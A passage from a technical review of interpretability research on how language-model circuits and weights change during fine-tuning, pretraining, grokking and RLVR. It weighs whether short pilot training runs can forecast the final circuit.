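On nearly every task, attention components moved farther than MLP components and were less stable. Chen and colleagues link this to earlier research associating attention with skills, such as continuing a pattern, and MLPs with knowledge, such as facts about people and places. They compared two skill tasks, Induction and Reverse (reversing a list of numbers), with two factual tasks, FEVER and zsRE. The Induction circuit included 75% of Mistral-7B's attention components and 6% of its MLP components, while the zsRE circuit included 37% of the attention components and 56% of the MLP components.

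| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 24 |
| Reverse | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 34 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 15 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 18 |

The MLPs also moved nearly twice as far on the skill tasks as on the factual ones, so the difference between the two kinds of task isn't limited to the attention components. But the model improved more on the skill tasks, and some of the extra movement may reflect that larger improvement rather than the kind of task.

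Circuits changed even when the model had little left to learn. Mistral-7B already answered more than 85% of the Gender questions correctly before fine-tuning, and training added only 3 points. Its circuit still moved by 0.89 in attention and 0.95 in the MLPs. Gender was the only task in this comparison where the MLPs moved farther than attention. On average, attention moved 0.98 on three tasks the model already did well and 1.64 on three it did badly. Chen and colleagues then repeated the three easier tasks using only examples the original model had answered correctly. The circuits moved similar distances even though accuracy could no longer improve, and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points.

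It is unclear how much of this is real movement. Two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint with different examples would also lie some distance apart. Chen and colleagues don't report that distance, but it would not be negligible, since the original model's stability on Induction was only 0.63.

Training on more tasks increased the movement. With Induction as the target, attention distance was 1.43 when the model trained on Induction alone and 1.85 when it also trained on ten other tasks. The distance also grew when the other tasks relied on more of the same components. For Gender, it rose from 1.44 to 1.67 as the proportion of shared, conflicting components rose from 6% to 16%. It was 0.89 when the second task was science questions. A pilot on the target task alone would therefore tend to underestimate the movement, so a pilot needs the same mixture of data as the full run.

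The amount of data made almost no difference to how far the circuit moved. With IOI as the target, attention moved 1.57 in a run on 500 examples and 1.50 in a run on 100,000, while attention stability rose from 0.55 to 0.70. If all these runs lasted ten epochs, the largest made 200 times as many updates as the smallest. A pilot on a small sample can apparently show how far a circuit will move at full scale, but the circuit may end up in a different place.

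### When the circuit settles

Chen and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on Induction alone and reported the measures after each epoch.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Circuit distance | Circuit stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 38% | 1.46 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 88% | 1.35 | 0.89 |

After one epoch, the circuit already differed from the original about as much as it would at the end of training. But it was much less stable than before training, and it didn't regain that stability until the seventh epoch. A researcher who examined the circuit after one epoch would have seen that it was changing, but the circuit they found would have depended heavily on which examples they used.

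The accuracy figures are a reason for caution. Training a model on a single task doesn't normally leave it unable to do that task for several epochs, and the paper doesn't explain why this happened. The timing may be different in a run that improves smoothly.

Even a perfectly flat distance curve would not show that the circuit had reached its final form, because the curve measures distance from the start. Two circuits can be equally far from the start and far from each other. If the distances use the same scale throughout, the distance $d$ between the circuits after the first and tenth epochs must satisfy

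$$|1.35-1.25| \;\le\; d \;\le\; 1.35+1.25,$$

so it lies somewhere between 0.10 and 2.60. At the lower end, a one-epoch pilot would have found almost exactly the final circuit. At the upper end, the static circuit would have been a much better forecast than the pilot. Chen and colleagues could settle this without any more training by computing the distance from each checkpoint to the last one.

In their study of models learning arithmetic, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of mathematical problem. They took ten checkpoints and counted the components and connections that entered or left the circuit between each checkpoint and the next. These counts fell steadily as accuracy rose. They are more informative than the circuit's distance from its starting point, because the circuit at any checkpoint can differ from the final one by no more than the sum of the later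 changes.

Their summary figure, however, is an average over the whole run. If the initial circuit has $N$ components (or connections), and $c_k$ of them enter or leave during the $k$-th of $n$ intervals between checkpoints, the rate of change is

$$\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}{n\,N},$$

expressed as a percentage. An early burst and a slow, even change can give the same average. By this measure, connections changed two to three times as much as components. Part of that gap is built into the definitions, since a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does.

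The batch sizes and amounts of data imply that these runs lasted only about 100 to 500 updates. Wang and colleagues saw the same convergence when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. They describe a warm-up phase but don't say what happened to the learning rate afterwards. If it fell, smaller weight updates would explain some of the apparent convergence.

Most new components appeared in the middle and later layers, and most connection changes occurred in the middle layers. The early layers changed very little. It might therefore be possible to forecast which layers will change even when forecasts of individual components fail.

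### The same circuit, made stronger

A large circuit distance might reflect stronger connections more than new ones. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI for up to 100 epochs and found clear evidence of strengthening. They searched for the circuit at seven points during fine-tuning, using path patching, the method that first revealed it. The gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names grew from about 3.6 before training to 6.3 after one epoch and 26.8 after 100.

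Chhabra and colleagues found no new algorithm at any point. The existing heads performed their functions more strongly, and additional heads began performing the same functions. Some backup name movers, which normally copy the name only when the main name movers are disabled, became regular name movers.

They also ran the original circuit alone inside each fine-tuned model. It produced 81% of the newly found circuit's gap after both one and three epochs, 90% after ten, and 98% after 100. Someone who stopped a pilot after three epochs would have correctly predicted reuse but greatly overestimated the new heads' final importance. The new heads' small contribution at the end may partly reflect the kind of compensation seen in the original IOI study.

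Chen and colleagues think fine-tuning normally causes migration, even for tasks a model already does well, but the two sets of findings are compatible. In GPT-2 small, the original circuit's output grew several times larger, and circuit distance would count that growth as movement. The models and training data also differ, so strengthening may not account for all the movement in Mistral-7B. Correlating connection rankings from before and after fine-tuning would help separate strengthening from migration. Chen and colleagues already compute such correlations to assess stability, but only within a checkpoint.

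### Choosing weights from the old circuit or the finished one

If circuits move as much as Chen and colleagues believe, the static circuit should be a poor guide to which weights to train. They tested this on Mistral-7B by training only the 800 components of the static circuit, about a fifth of the total. As a control, they trained only 800 random components with the same proportions of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, with science questions as the second task, both restricted runs beat training all the weights, but the static circuit had no clear advantage over the random components. The benefit apparently came from training fewer weights, not from choosing the right ones.

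Changing the number of components from 500 to 4,000 made little difference. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed between 71% and 76% with the static circuit and between 72% and 75% with random components. Chen and colleagues report an advantage for the static circuit at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but at that size it covered nearly 80% of the model. The static circuit did better in the tests of the 1% pilot, where it beat randomly chosen weights on arithmetic by 12 percentage points. Those tests selected single weights instead of whole matrices, which may explain the difference.

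Other researchers have reported large benefits from training only a static circuit. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because those studies mostly used factual tasks, where the circuit changes less. To check, they trained models to lose either the ability to answer biology questions or the ability to do Induction, while keeping their performance on science questions. On biology, training the static circuit beat training random components by 2.0 percentage points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. On Induction, the advantages were 0.3 and 0.8 points. The pattern fits their explanation, but the differences between tasks are small, and there were only two tasks.

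They then replaced the static circuit with the circuit from a finished, unrestricted run and started again from the original model. Training only those components improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. This result gives an estimate of how useful a perfect forecast would be, although for only one target task. A developer can't use the method to avoid the full run, because it requires that run first.

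Wang and colleagues' method for choosing layers also requires a finished run. They compared the circuits before and after fine-tuning, picked the five layers whose connections had changed most, and gave those layers more trainable LoRA parameters in a new run. Accuracy was on average 4 percentage points higher than with five random layers. The gain was 10.5 points on number sequences but only 0.5 on multiplication and division. They did not try choosing layers using only the circuit from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on knowing how fine-tuning changed the circuit.

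### An early burst that looks the same for different objectives

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the first few steps. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on conversations that demonstrated helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. The runs used LoRA and lasted 300 or 400 steps. In additional runs, they saved a checkpoint every 5 steps up to about step 50.

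Malhotra and colleagues tracked the shape of the model's activations across checkpoints rather than looking for circuits. At each checkpoint they ran the model on 250 prompts of one type and recorded its activations at the last token, so that each prompt became a point in a high-dimensional space. They described the shape of this cloud of points using persistent homology, which links all points closer together than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. They used the difference between the loop records at successive checkpoints to measure how fast the shape was changing.

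The change peaked and then quickly declined. The peak came at steps 15 to 20 in Gemma-3-1B and at steps 5 to 10 in Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the change was significantly more concentrated in the first third of the checkpoints than if the checkpoints had been in random order. The curves hardly varied with the seed in the three models where the team tested this.

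The larger models peaked earlier, but size may not be the reason, because the four models come from different families and Phi-3-mini had already been through instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues' three models also each came from a different family, so size may not explain why circuits changed most in the largest, which had 6.7 billion parameters.

The most important finding for a pilot is that Malhotra and colleagues, with three seeds for each of three kinds of conversation data, could not distinguish the kinds during the early burst. Differences appeared mainly towards the end of training, although the late differences were seen only in single runs. A pilot of 50 steps might therefore capture most of the movement and still miss what distinguishes one kind of fine-tuning from another. The burst may largely be the model adapting to the conversation format, which all three datasets share.

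Changes in the shape of the cloud are also only indirect evidence about circuits. If every point shifted or rotated together, the shape would stay the same, but later components would receive different signals.

### Fast changes in behaviour and slow changes in representation

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found a much slower process. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand into lower-level symbols in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of these expansions.

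The models soon stopped producing the other half, but when a missing expansion appeared earlier in a sequence, they continued to treat it as equivalent to the ones they still produced. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

The explanation of Luo and colleagues depends on how the weights move. With Adam, a standard training algorithm, each update has a size of roughly the learning rate $\eta$. When the data keep pushing a weight in the same direction, it moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. When the updates are random noise, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore

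$$t_{\text{steady}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^{2}}.$$

They repeated the fine-tuning at three learning rates. The change in output followed the first rule, and the deterioration of the internal representation followed the second. They also changed the loss function so that it stopped pushing down outputs that were already very unlikely. The suppression levelled off, but the representation deteriorated on the same schedule as before, which supports noise as the cause of the deterioration.

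A 34-million-parameter model trained on English and French behaved similarly. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after step 100. Before that deterioration, a little bilingual training brought French back immediately. Two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed this delay between losing the output and losing the representation only in some cases, so it may not be general in larger models.

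This late change is compatible with the early burst in Malhotra and colleagues' study. Their runs lasted at most 400 steps, while some of Luo and colleagues' lasted 10 million, and the slow drift affects abilities the model no longer needs for the new data. The circuit for the target task could settle early while the mechanism for an abandoned behaviour remains at first and then slowly decays. To find out whether fine-tuning will remove an unwanted mechanism, a pilot would have to continue long after the behaviour has disappeared.

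Lowering the learning rate makes this harder, because a pilot at 1% of the normal rate would need about 100 times as many steps to show the same steady change and 10,000 times as many to show the same random drift.

### How long a pilot would have to be

For skill tasks, one epoch of a ten-epoch run may show that the circuit will change, but probably not what the final circuit will be. In the Induction run, the circuit took seven epochs to become as consistent as the original model's, so a pilot of that length would skip only 30% of the training. Shorter pilots might work for arithmetic, where Wang and colleagues saw changes shrink steadily within a few hundred updates, but nobody has measured how closely those early circuits matched the final ones.

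A developer can decide when to stop the pilot while it is running, because measuring circuit stability requires only the current checkpoint. After stability initially falls, the developer could continue the pilot until stability has recovered and the circuit barely changes between checkpoints. High stability alone isn't enough, because stability was also fairly high before the circuit began to change. Even when both conditions are met, the circuit could still reorganise later.

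For knowledge tasks, the static circuit is a more reasonable forecast, and a very short pilot may give a worse one. When Chen and colleagues trained only the static circuit's components on the biology questions, circuit distance reached 1.66 after two epochs and fell to 1.11 by the tenth. Stopping at the peak would have overstated the final change by about half. A pilot on this kind of task would have to run past the peak, to about the sixth of the ten epochs in this case, before its distance came close to the final value.

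## Circuits that keep changing after performance has levelled off

A developer who ends a pilot when accuracy stops improving assumes the circuit has stopped changing too. The most detailed evidence on this comes from pretraining and from small networks trained from scratch, not from fine-tuning. In both settings, circuits kept changing after the model had learned the task.

### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b

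*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows one circuit through the pretraining of Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, 16 layers and 8 attention heads per layer. The task is to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", so the model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the end of the phrase, and choose the matching verb. A pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. Accuracy rose from below 2% at step 512 to 99.0% at step 2,000, which was 1.4% of the way through training, and was 94.8% at the end of training, at step 143,000.

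At each checkpoint, the team ran two tests on every head's output at the end of the phrase. To test necessity, they replaced the output with its average and measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared. To test sufficiency, they copied in the output from the sentence with the opposite subject and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb. A head's score below is the lower of the two results. The team also ranked the MLP neurons at the subject with a gradient-based method similar to attribution patching, and estimated how many top-ranked neurons were needed to reach 50% on both tests. "L15 H7" means head 7 in layer 15, counting from zero.

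| Step | Share of training | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 3.5% | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 5.6% | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 12.6% | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 35.0% | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 100% | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

L13 H7 overtook L15 H7 between steps 8,000 and 18,000, long after accuracy had levelled off. The circuit lost most of its neurons before step 5,000. The number of neurons rose again after step 18,000, and with a stricter threshold of 70% it also rebounded at the end, so the circuit shrinks most clearly in the first eighth of training.

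The neurons changed less than the heads. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. To find out which head each neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues altered the neuron and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated the test while holding one head's input from that neuron fixed. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the important neurons worked mainly through L15 H7. After a mixed period, most worked through L13 H7 by the end.

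An analyst who stopped at step 2,000 would have named L15 H7 as the main route and dismissed L13 H7. The forecast would still have scored well on circuit overlap, because three of the five highest-scoring heads at step 2,000 were also in the top five at the end (60%, compared with about 4% by chance). One of those three is L15 H7, which counts as a correct prediction although its score had fallen to 3.9%. Comparing top-ranked lists can therefore miss a change of main route unless the comparison also accounts for the size of each component's effect.

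The same analyst would have been broadly right about the algorithm, since the model still detected the subject's number, carried it forward and chose a verb. But the analyst would have missed that L13 H7 eventually took the number from the preposition as well as the subject, whereas the early heads took it almost entirely from the subject. The connection from the preposition became about half as strong as the one from the subject. By then the model was also storing the number at an intermediate word, which it had barely done at step 2,000.

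Yao and colleagues found similar shifts in Pythia-410m, a smaller model than Pythia-1b. In all ten training runs they examined, the top three heads at step 2,000 were not the same as at the end. The leading head changed in six runs, two of which had spikes in their training loss. In the eight runs without spikes, a forecast of the leading head made at step 2,000 would have been right half the time.

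### Induction heads that change jobs

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found similar turnover during the pretraining of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about a billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The set of heads that first showed this attention pattern and the final set had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29 to 0.33. In OLMo 1B, the set changed because new heads joined it. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads also lost the pattern.

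Whether those heads left the circuit depended on what they did next. In Pythia, three of them became attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Disabling these three heads lowered accuracy on an artificial copying test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. One OLMoE head completely lost the induction pattern and began detecting repeated tokens, an earlier step of the same algorithm. Disabling it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. An analyst who tracked only attention patterns would have wrongly concluded that this head no longer mattered.

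This evidence is weaker than the agreement study's. Xu started the comparison when the first induction heads appeared, not when performance levelled off, so some of the turnover may be ordinary learning. Accuracy on the copying test was also only 4–5% at the final checkpoints, and the comparison covered one training run per model.

### Grokking, and the choice of plateau

In grokking, a network generalises to new examples long after it has fitted its training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113 (addition modulo 113). They trained the network on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon fitted these, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000.

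The finished network represents each number as a position on several circles and adds numbers by rotating around them. For inputs $a$ and $b$, its score for a possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder, so the terms add up there and partly cancel elsewhere. The network used only 5 of the 56 possible frequencies $k$.

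Nanda and colleagues tracked this algorithm by removing the five frequencies from the network's output or keeping only those five. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the new circuit formed while accuracy stayed flat. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then removed the memorised solution by about epoch 14,000, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

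An analyst who watched only training accuracy would have stopped near epoch 1,400 and concluded that the network memorises. That forecast would have been wrong about both the algorithm and the components. A closer look might have revealed signs of the later algorithm, because *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the memorising network as already having a distorted version of the frequency-based solution. Held-out accuracy is a much safer stopping signal, but the circuit keeps changing after that levels off too.

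### What happens after the network generalises

Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, measured this later change in one-layer transformers that learned addition or multiplication modulo 59, with 32 seeds for each task. The study describes a circuit by how strongly the network's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, vary at each frequency. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the strengths (squared amplitudes) at frequency $k$ in two networks, their cosine similarity is

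$$s(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_k P_kQ_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k P_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k Q_k^2}}.$$

The similarity is 1 when the networks use the same frequencies in the same proportions, and 0 when they share none. Two networks that each used five equally strong frequencies and shared one would score 0.2. For multiplication, Truong first reordered the numbers so that multiplying them corresponded to adding their positions. Without that step, two artificial circuits with different frequencies scored 0.9998 instead of 0.

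Truong compared each network at successive checkpoints with its own final state. Half of the reorganisation that followed the jump in test accuracy was complete after a median of 350 steps, and 90% after a median of 1,250 to 1,850 steps. The circuit kept changing in all 32 seeds for both tasks. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), another study of grokking, training ended at step 1,939, as soon as test accuracy reached 100%. If that network behaved like Truong's, training stopped before most of the reorganisation could happen.

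These percentages show the timing of the change but not its size. If a network were already at a similarity of 0.9 to its final state when accuracy jumped, half of the remaining reorganisation would be a rise of only 0.05. The measure also covers only the embeddings, so it could miss changes in the attention heads and the MLP.

An analyst who stopped when test accuracy levelled off would probably have identified the right algorithm and the main frequencies, but not their final strengths. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) supports the claim about the algorithm and main frequencies. Across five seeds, a measure of how closely the network followed the frequency-based solution levelled off after generalisation and only fluctuated, while another measure of its internal representation kept falling slowly.

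In the main experiment, Truong took pairs of networks that had not yet generalised and separated each network's weights into an overall size and a direction. Truong then combined one network's size with the other's direction and continued training. In all 40 combinations, the final circuit was closer to the circuit of the network that supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle favoured neither network. The weights therefore contained information about the final frequencies before test accuracy rose.

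The closer a network was to generalising, the more firmly its frequencies were fixed. When Truong gradually turned one network's weights towards the other's, networks far from generalising switched to the other circuit after 24% to 44% of the turn, while those close to it switched after 64% to 89%. A pilot stopped shortly before generalisation would therefore predict the final frequencies more reliably than one stopped much earlier.

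A pilot with another seed would have been almost useless for this purpose. All 32 networks trained on a task solved it, but no two reached a similarity of 0.9. The average was only 0.18 to 0.20, barely above the 0.17 or so expected from choosing five equally strong frequencies at random from the 29 available. Fine-tuning seeds should matter less, because a pilot and a full run start from the same pretrained weights, while Truong's networks started from different random ones.

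### Whether fine-tuning would do the same

Most fine-tuning runs are probably too short for a shift like the one in Pythia-1b. L13 H7 became the leading head at least 6,000 steps, or more than 12 billion tokens, after the model had learned agreement. The arithmetic runs in which Wang and colleagues saw circuits converge lasted a few hundred updates. Pythia-1b was also still learning many other things from general text, which may have caused its agreement circuit to rearrange. A model fine-tuned on a narrow task has less left to learn once it has solved the task, though a long run on a broad mixture of data would be more like pretraining.

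Low learning rates make a grokking-style cleanup less likely still. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, and tested it in 293 runs:

$$T_{\text{generalise}}-T_{\text{fit}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{fit}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{generalise}}\rVert^2}.$$

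Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and the logarithm compares the size of the weights at the two points. In the experiments with 32 seeds, $\eta$ was 0.001 and $\lambda$ was 1, so $1/(\eta\lambda)$ was 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and weight decay of 0.01, it would be 10 million steps. LoRA also changes the direction of this pressure, because weight decay shrinks the added matrices, which pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights.

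Grokking may also be a poor model of language-model training in general. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that outside algorithmic tasks, researchers have produced it only by starting with unusually large weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nobody has shown that numerical results from grokking studies carry over to large-scale pretraining. The formula therefore can't rule out late changes with other causes, and Yao and colleagues don't know what caused the shift in Pythia-1b.

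Fine-tuning usually starts with a circuit already in place, which could make late reorganisation less likely. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early agreement circuit formed from whatever features happened to be useful, then served as scaffolding for a more specialised one. A pretrained model may already have gone through this process for familiar tasks, though not for an ability that fine-tuning teaches from scratch.

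An existing circuit doesn't necessarily stay fixed. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined continual pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on new text. The circuits for recalling facts changed sharply in the first of ten epochs, and their overlap with the original circuits kept declining afterwards, even though the new text resembled the original training data. The model's factual performance rose and fell during this period, so this is not an example of circuits changing while performance stays level.

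Training instability can also replace part of a circuit without affecting behaviour. In one of the two disturbed Pythia-410m runs, the loss spiked around step 83,000. Agreement accuracy did not fall, but none of the 12 subject neurons that had mattered at step 50,000 were among the 30 that mattered at the end. A developer can't predict such a spike from a pilot, but can see it in the full run's loss curve and re-examine the circuit.

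## Reinforcement learning runs predicted from their first steps

Short pilot runs have worked best as forecasts for reinforcement learning. Researchers have used the first 15% to 20% of an RLVR run to predict weights that score about as well on mathematics as the fully trained model. This evidence comes from real fine-tuning runs, but it concerns weights and behaviour rather than circuits, which only a few related studies examine.

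Most of these runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and a program gives each one a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if this value is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a good step in an answer that later goes wrong also becomes less likely. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

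### Nearly straight paths

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, followed individual weights through RLVR runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values $w_t$ at successive checkpoints and measured the fit by

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_t (w_t-\hat w_t)^2}{\sum_t (w_t-\bar w)^2},$$

where $\hat w_t$ is the line's value and $\bar w$ the weight's average. A weight that moves at a constant pace has an $R^2$ of 1. The median was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every RLVR run, and at least 70% of the weights exceeded 0.7. These figures leave out weights that never changed.

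The models' outputs changed almost as steadily. The original model wrote 64 solutions to each problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the team measured the probability that each later checkpoint assigned to every token of those solutions. The median $R^2$ of the log-probabilities was 0.73 to 0.84. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely. Because the original model wrote all the solutions, this test can't detect a way of reasoning that appears only after training.

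Wang and colleagues refer to 13 settings, but their results list 12 RLVR runs and one SFT run. The SFT run had a median $R^2$ of only 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens. They say it used the same base model as their main RLVR run, but their detailed results list a different Qwen model, trained on grade-school problems at 1,000 times the usual RLVR learning rate. The difference between the SFT and RLVR runs may therefore have causes other than the type of training.

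$R^2$ also tends to be fairly high for anything that changes gradually. A weight that took random steps with no preferred direction would have an average $R^2$ of about 0.44, however long the run. The SFT weights fit a line about as well as such a random walk would, but the RLVR weights fit much better.

A good fit to a whole run doesn't guarantee a good forecast from its beginning. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the main component of the weight changes at the first 10 checkpoints and used them to predict the next 5. For more than half of the parameters, $R^2$ was below zero, meaning the line predicted those 5 values worse than their average would have. This test is harsh because even a small error can make $R^2$ negative. If the true values are 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 and the line predicts 11 to 15,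 the slope is exactly right but $R^2$ is −1. Still, the result shows that many weights are hard to predict precisely, and the team trained a small predictor that allows for curved paths.

### Why the paths might be straight

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the rewards. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so each update does a poor job of separating the tokens that helped from those that didn't. Over many updates the resulting errors partly cancel, while patterns common to successful answers keep moving the weights in the same direction.

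The arithmetic is the same as in Luo and colleagues' study of forgetting, where steady movement grew with the number of steps and random movement with its square root. Suppose the random part of each update is ten times as large as the steady part. After 100 steps, both parts have moved the weights equally far, and after 2,500 steps, the steady part has moved them five times as far as the random part. If this account is right, a very short pilot measures mostly noise.

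For RLVR forecasts, Wang and colleagues likewise recommend taking the first of two checkpoints for extrapolation after the unstable start, about 20% to 30% of the way through the available steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that curves predicting the share of problems solved from the amount of computation were more stable when the fit left out the earliest part of training.

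Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the direction of training. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\delta=\theta-\theta_0$ the change so far, and $v_R$ the average direction that would make the original model's correct answers more likely. The GRPO gradient $g$ then satisfies

$$\Big\|\,g(\theta)-\frac{\bar p}{\sigma}\,v_R\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{\|K_S\|+2\kappa}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|+\frac{2CL}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

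Here $\bar p$ is the current success rate and $\sigma=\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$. $K_S$ measures how much the gradients of correct answers differ from one another, $\kappa$ how quickly gradients change as the weights move, $L$ the size of the largest gradient, and $C$ the curvature. The right-hand side is small when the weights are close to their starting values, so training there always pushes in roughly the direction $v_R$. The pace varies more than the direction, because the factor $\bar p/\sigma$ rises from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate goes from 20% to 80%.

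The theorem assumes "lazy" training, in which the gradient of each answer's log-probability hardly changes during the run. It also assumes a fixed mixture of problems and leaves out the limits GRPO places on each update.

Under these assumptions, the theorem only weakly supports the noise explanation, because it describes the average gradient, where the noise has already been averaged out. Lazy training would also make SFT follow a nearly straight path, because SFT averages the same type of gradient over a fixed set of answers. The theorem therefore can't explain why the SFT run was less linear.

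The team ran experiments to rule out three other explanations:

- **Small updates.** Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average $R^2$ above 0.7. So did the weights in a run with ten times the usual learning rate, although AIME accuracy fell from 42% to 32%.
- **The optimizer.** AdamW, a variant of Adam, smooths successive updates. With plain gradient descent, which does not, the median $R^2$ was still 0.81.
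- **Earlier SFT.** Qwen3-8B went straight from pretraining to RLVR and reached 0.87.

The evidence against small updates as the explanation is the least complete. Even the higher RLVR learning rate was a hundredth of the rate in the SFT run. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT and distillation (training on another model's answers) changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did, which gives their path more room to curve.

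To test the noise explanation, Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT in two ways. First, they reversed the training signal for randomly chosen tokens. Second, they cut each answer at a random point and sometimes reversed the signal for everything before it. The median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58 with the first method and 0.57 with the second, but fell again when they added too much noise. Noise can evidently make training straighter, but it closed less than half of the gap to most RLVR runs.

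The noise may also have worked partly by slowing training. Reversing a quarter of the tokens halves the average signal, so the model moves a shorter distance along a curved path, and a shorter stretch of a curve is closer to a straight line. A noiseless SFT run at a lower learning rate would help separate the two effects.

### Extending the line with RELEX

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, turned this regularity into a forecasting method called RELEX. For each weight matrix, they record the change from the original model at every step of the pilot. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, then gives the single direction $v$ that accounts for most of the change. The position along that direction at step $t$ is $c_t=\Delta W_t\cdot v$. They fit a line $c_t\approx at+b$ and predict the weights at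 a later step $T$ as

$$\hat W_T=W_0+(aT+b)\,v.$$

Take a matrix with only two weights, observed three times during a 75-step pilot, with the changes in thousandths.

| Step | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Position along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.72 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 3 |

The main direction is $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$. At step 25, the position along $v$ is $0.8\times0.74+0.6\times0.68=1$. The position grows by 1 every 25 steps, so the line predicts 20 at step 500, or changes of 16 and 12 in the two weights. Multiplying the changes at step 75 by 500/75 would give 15.6 and 12.5 instead, because it also enlarges the random deviation at that step. RELEX discards deviations from $v$ before extending the line.

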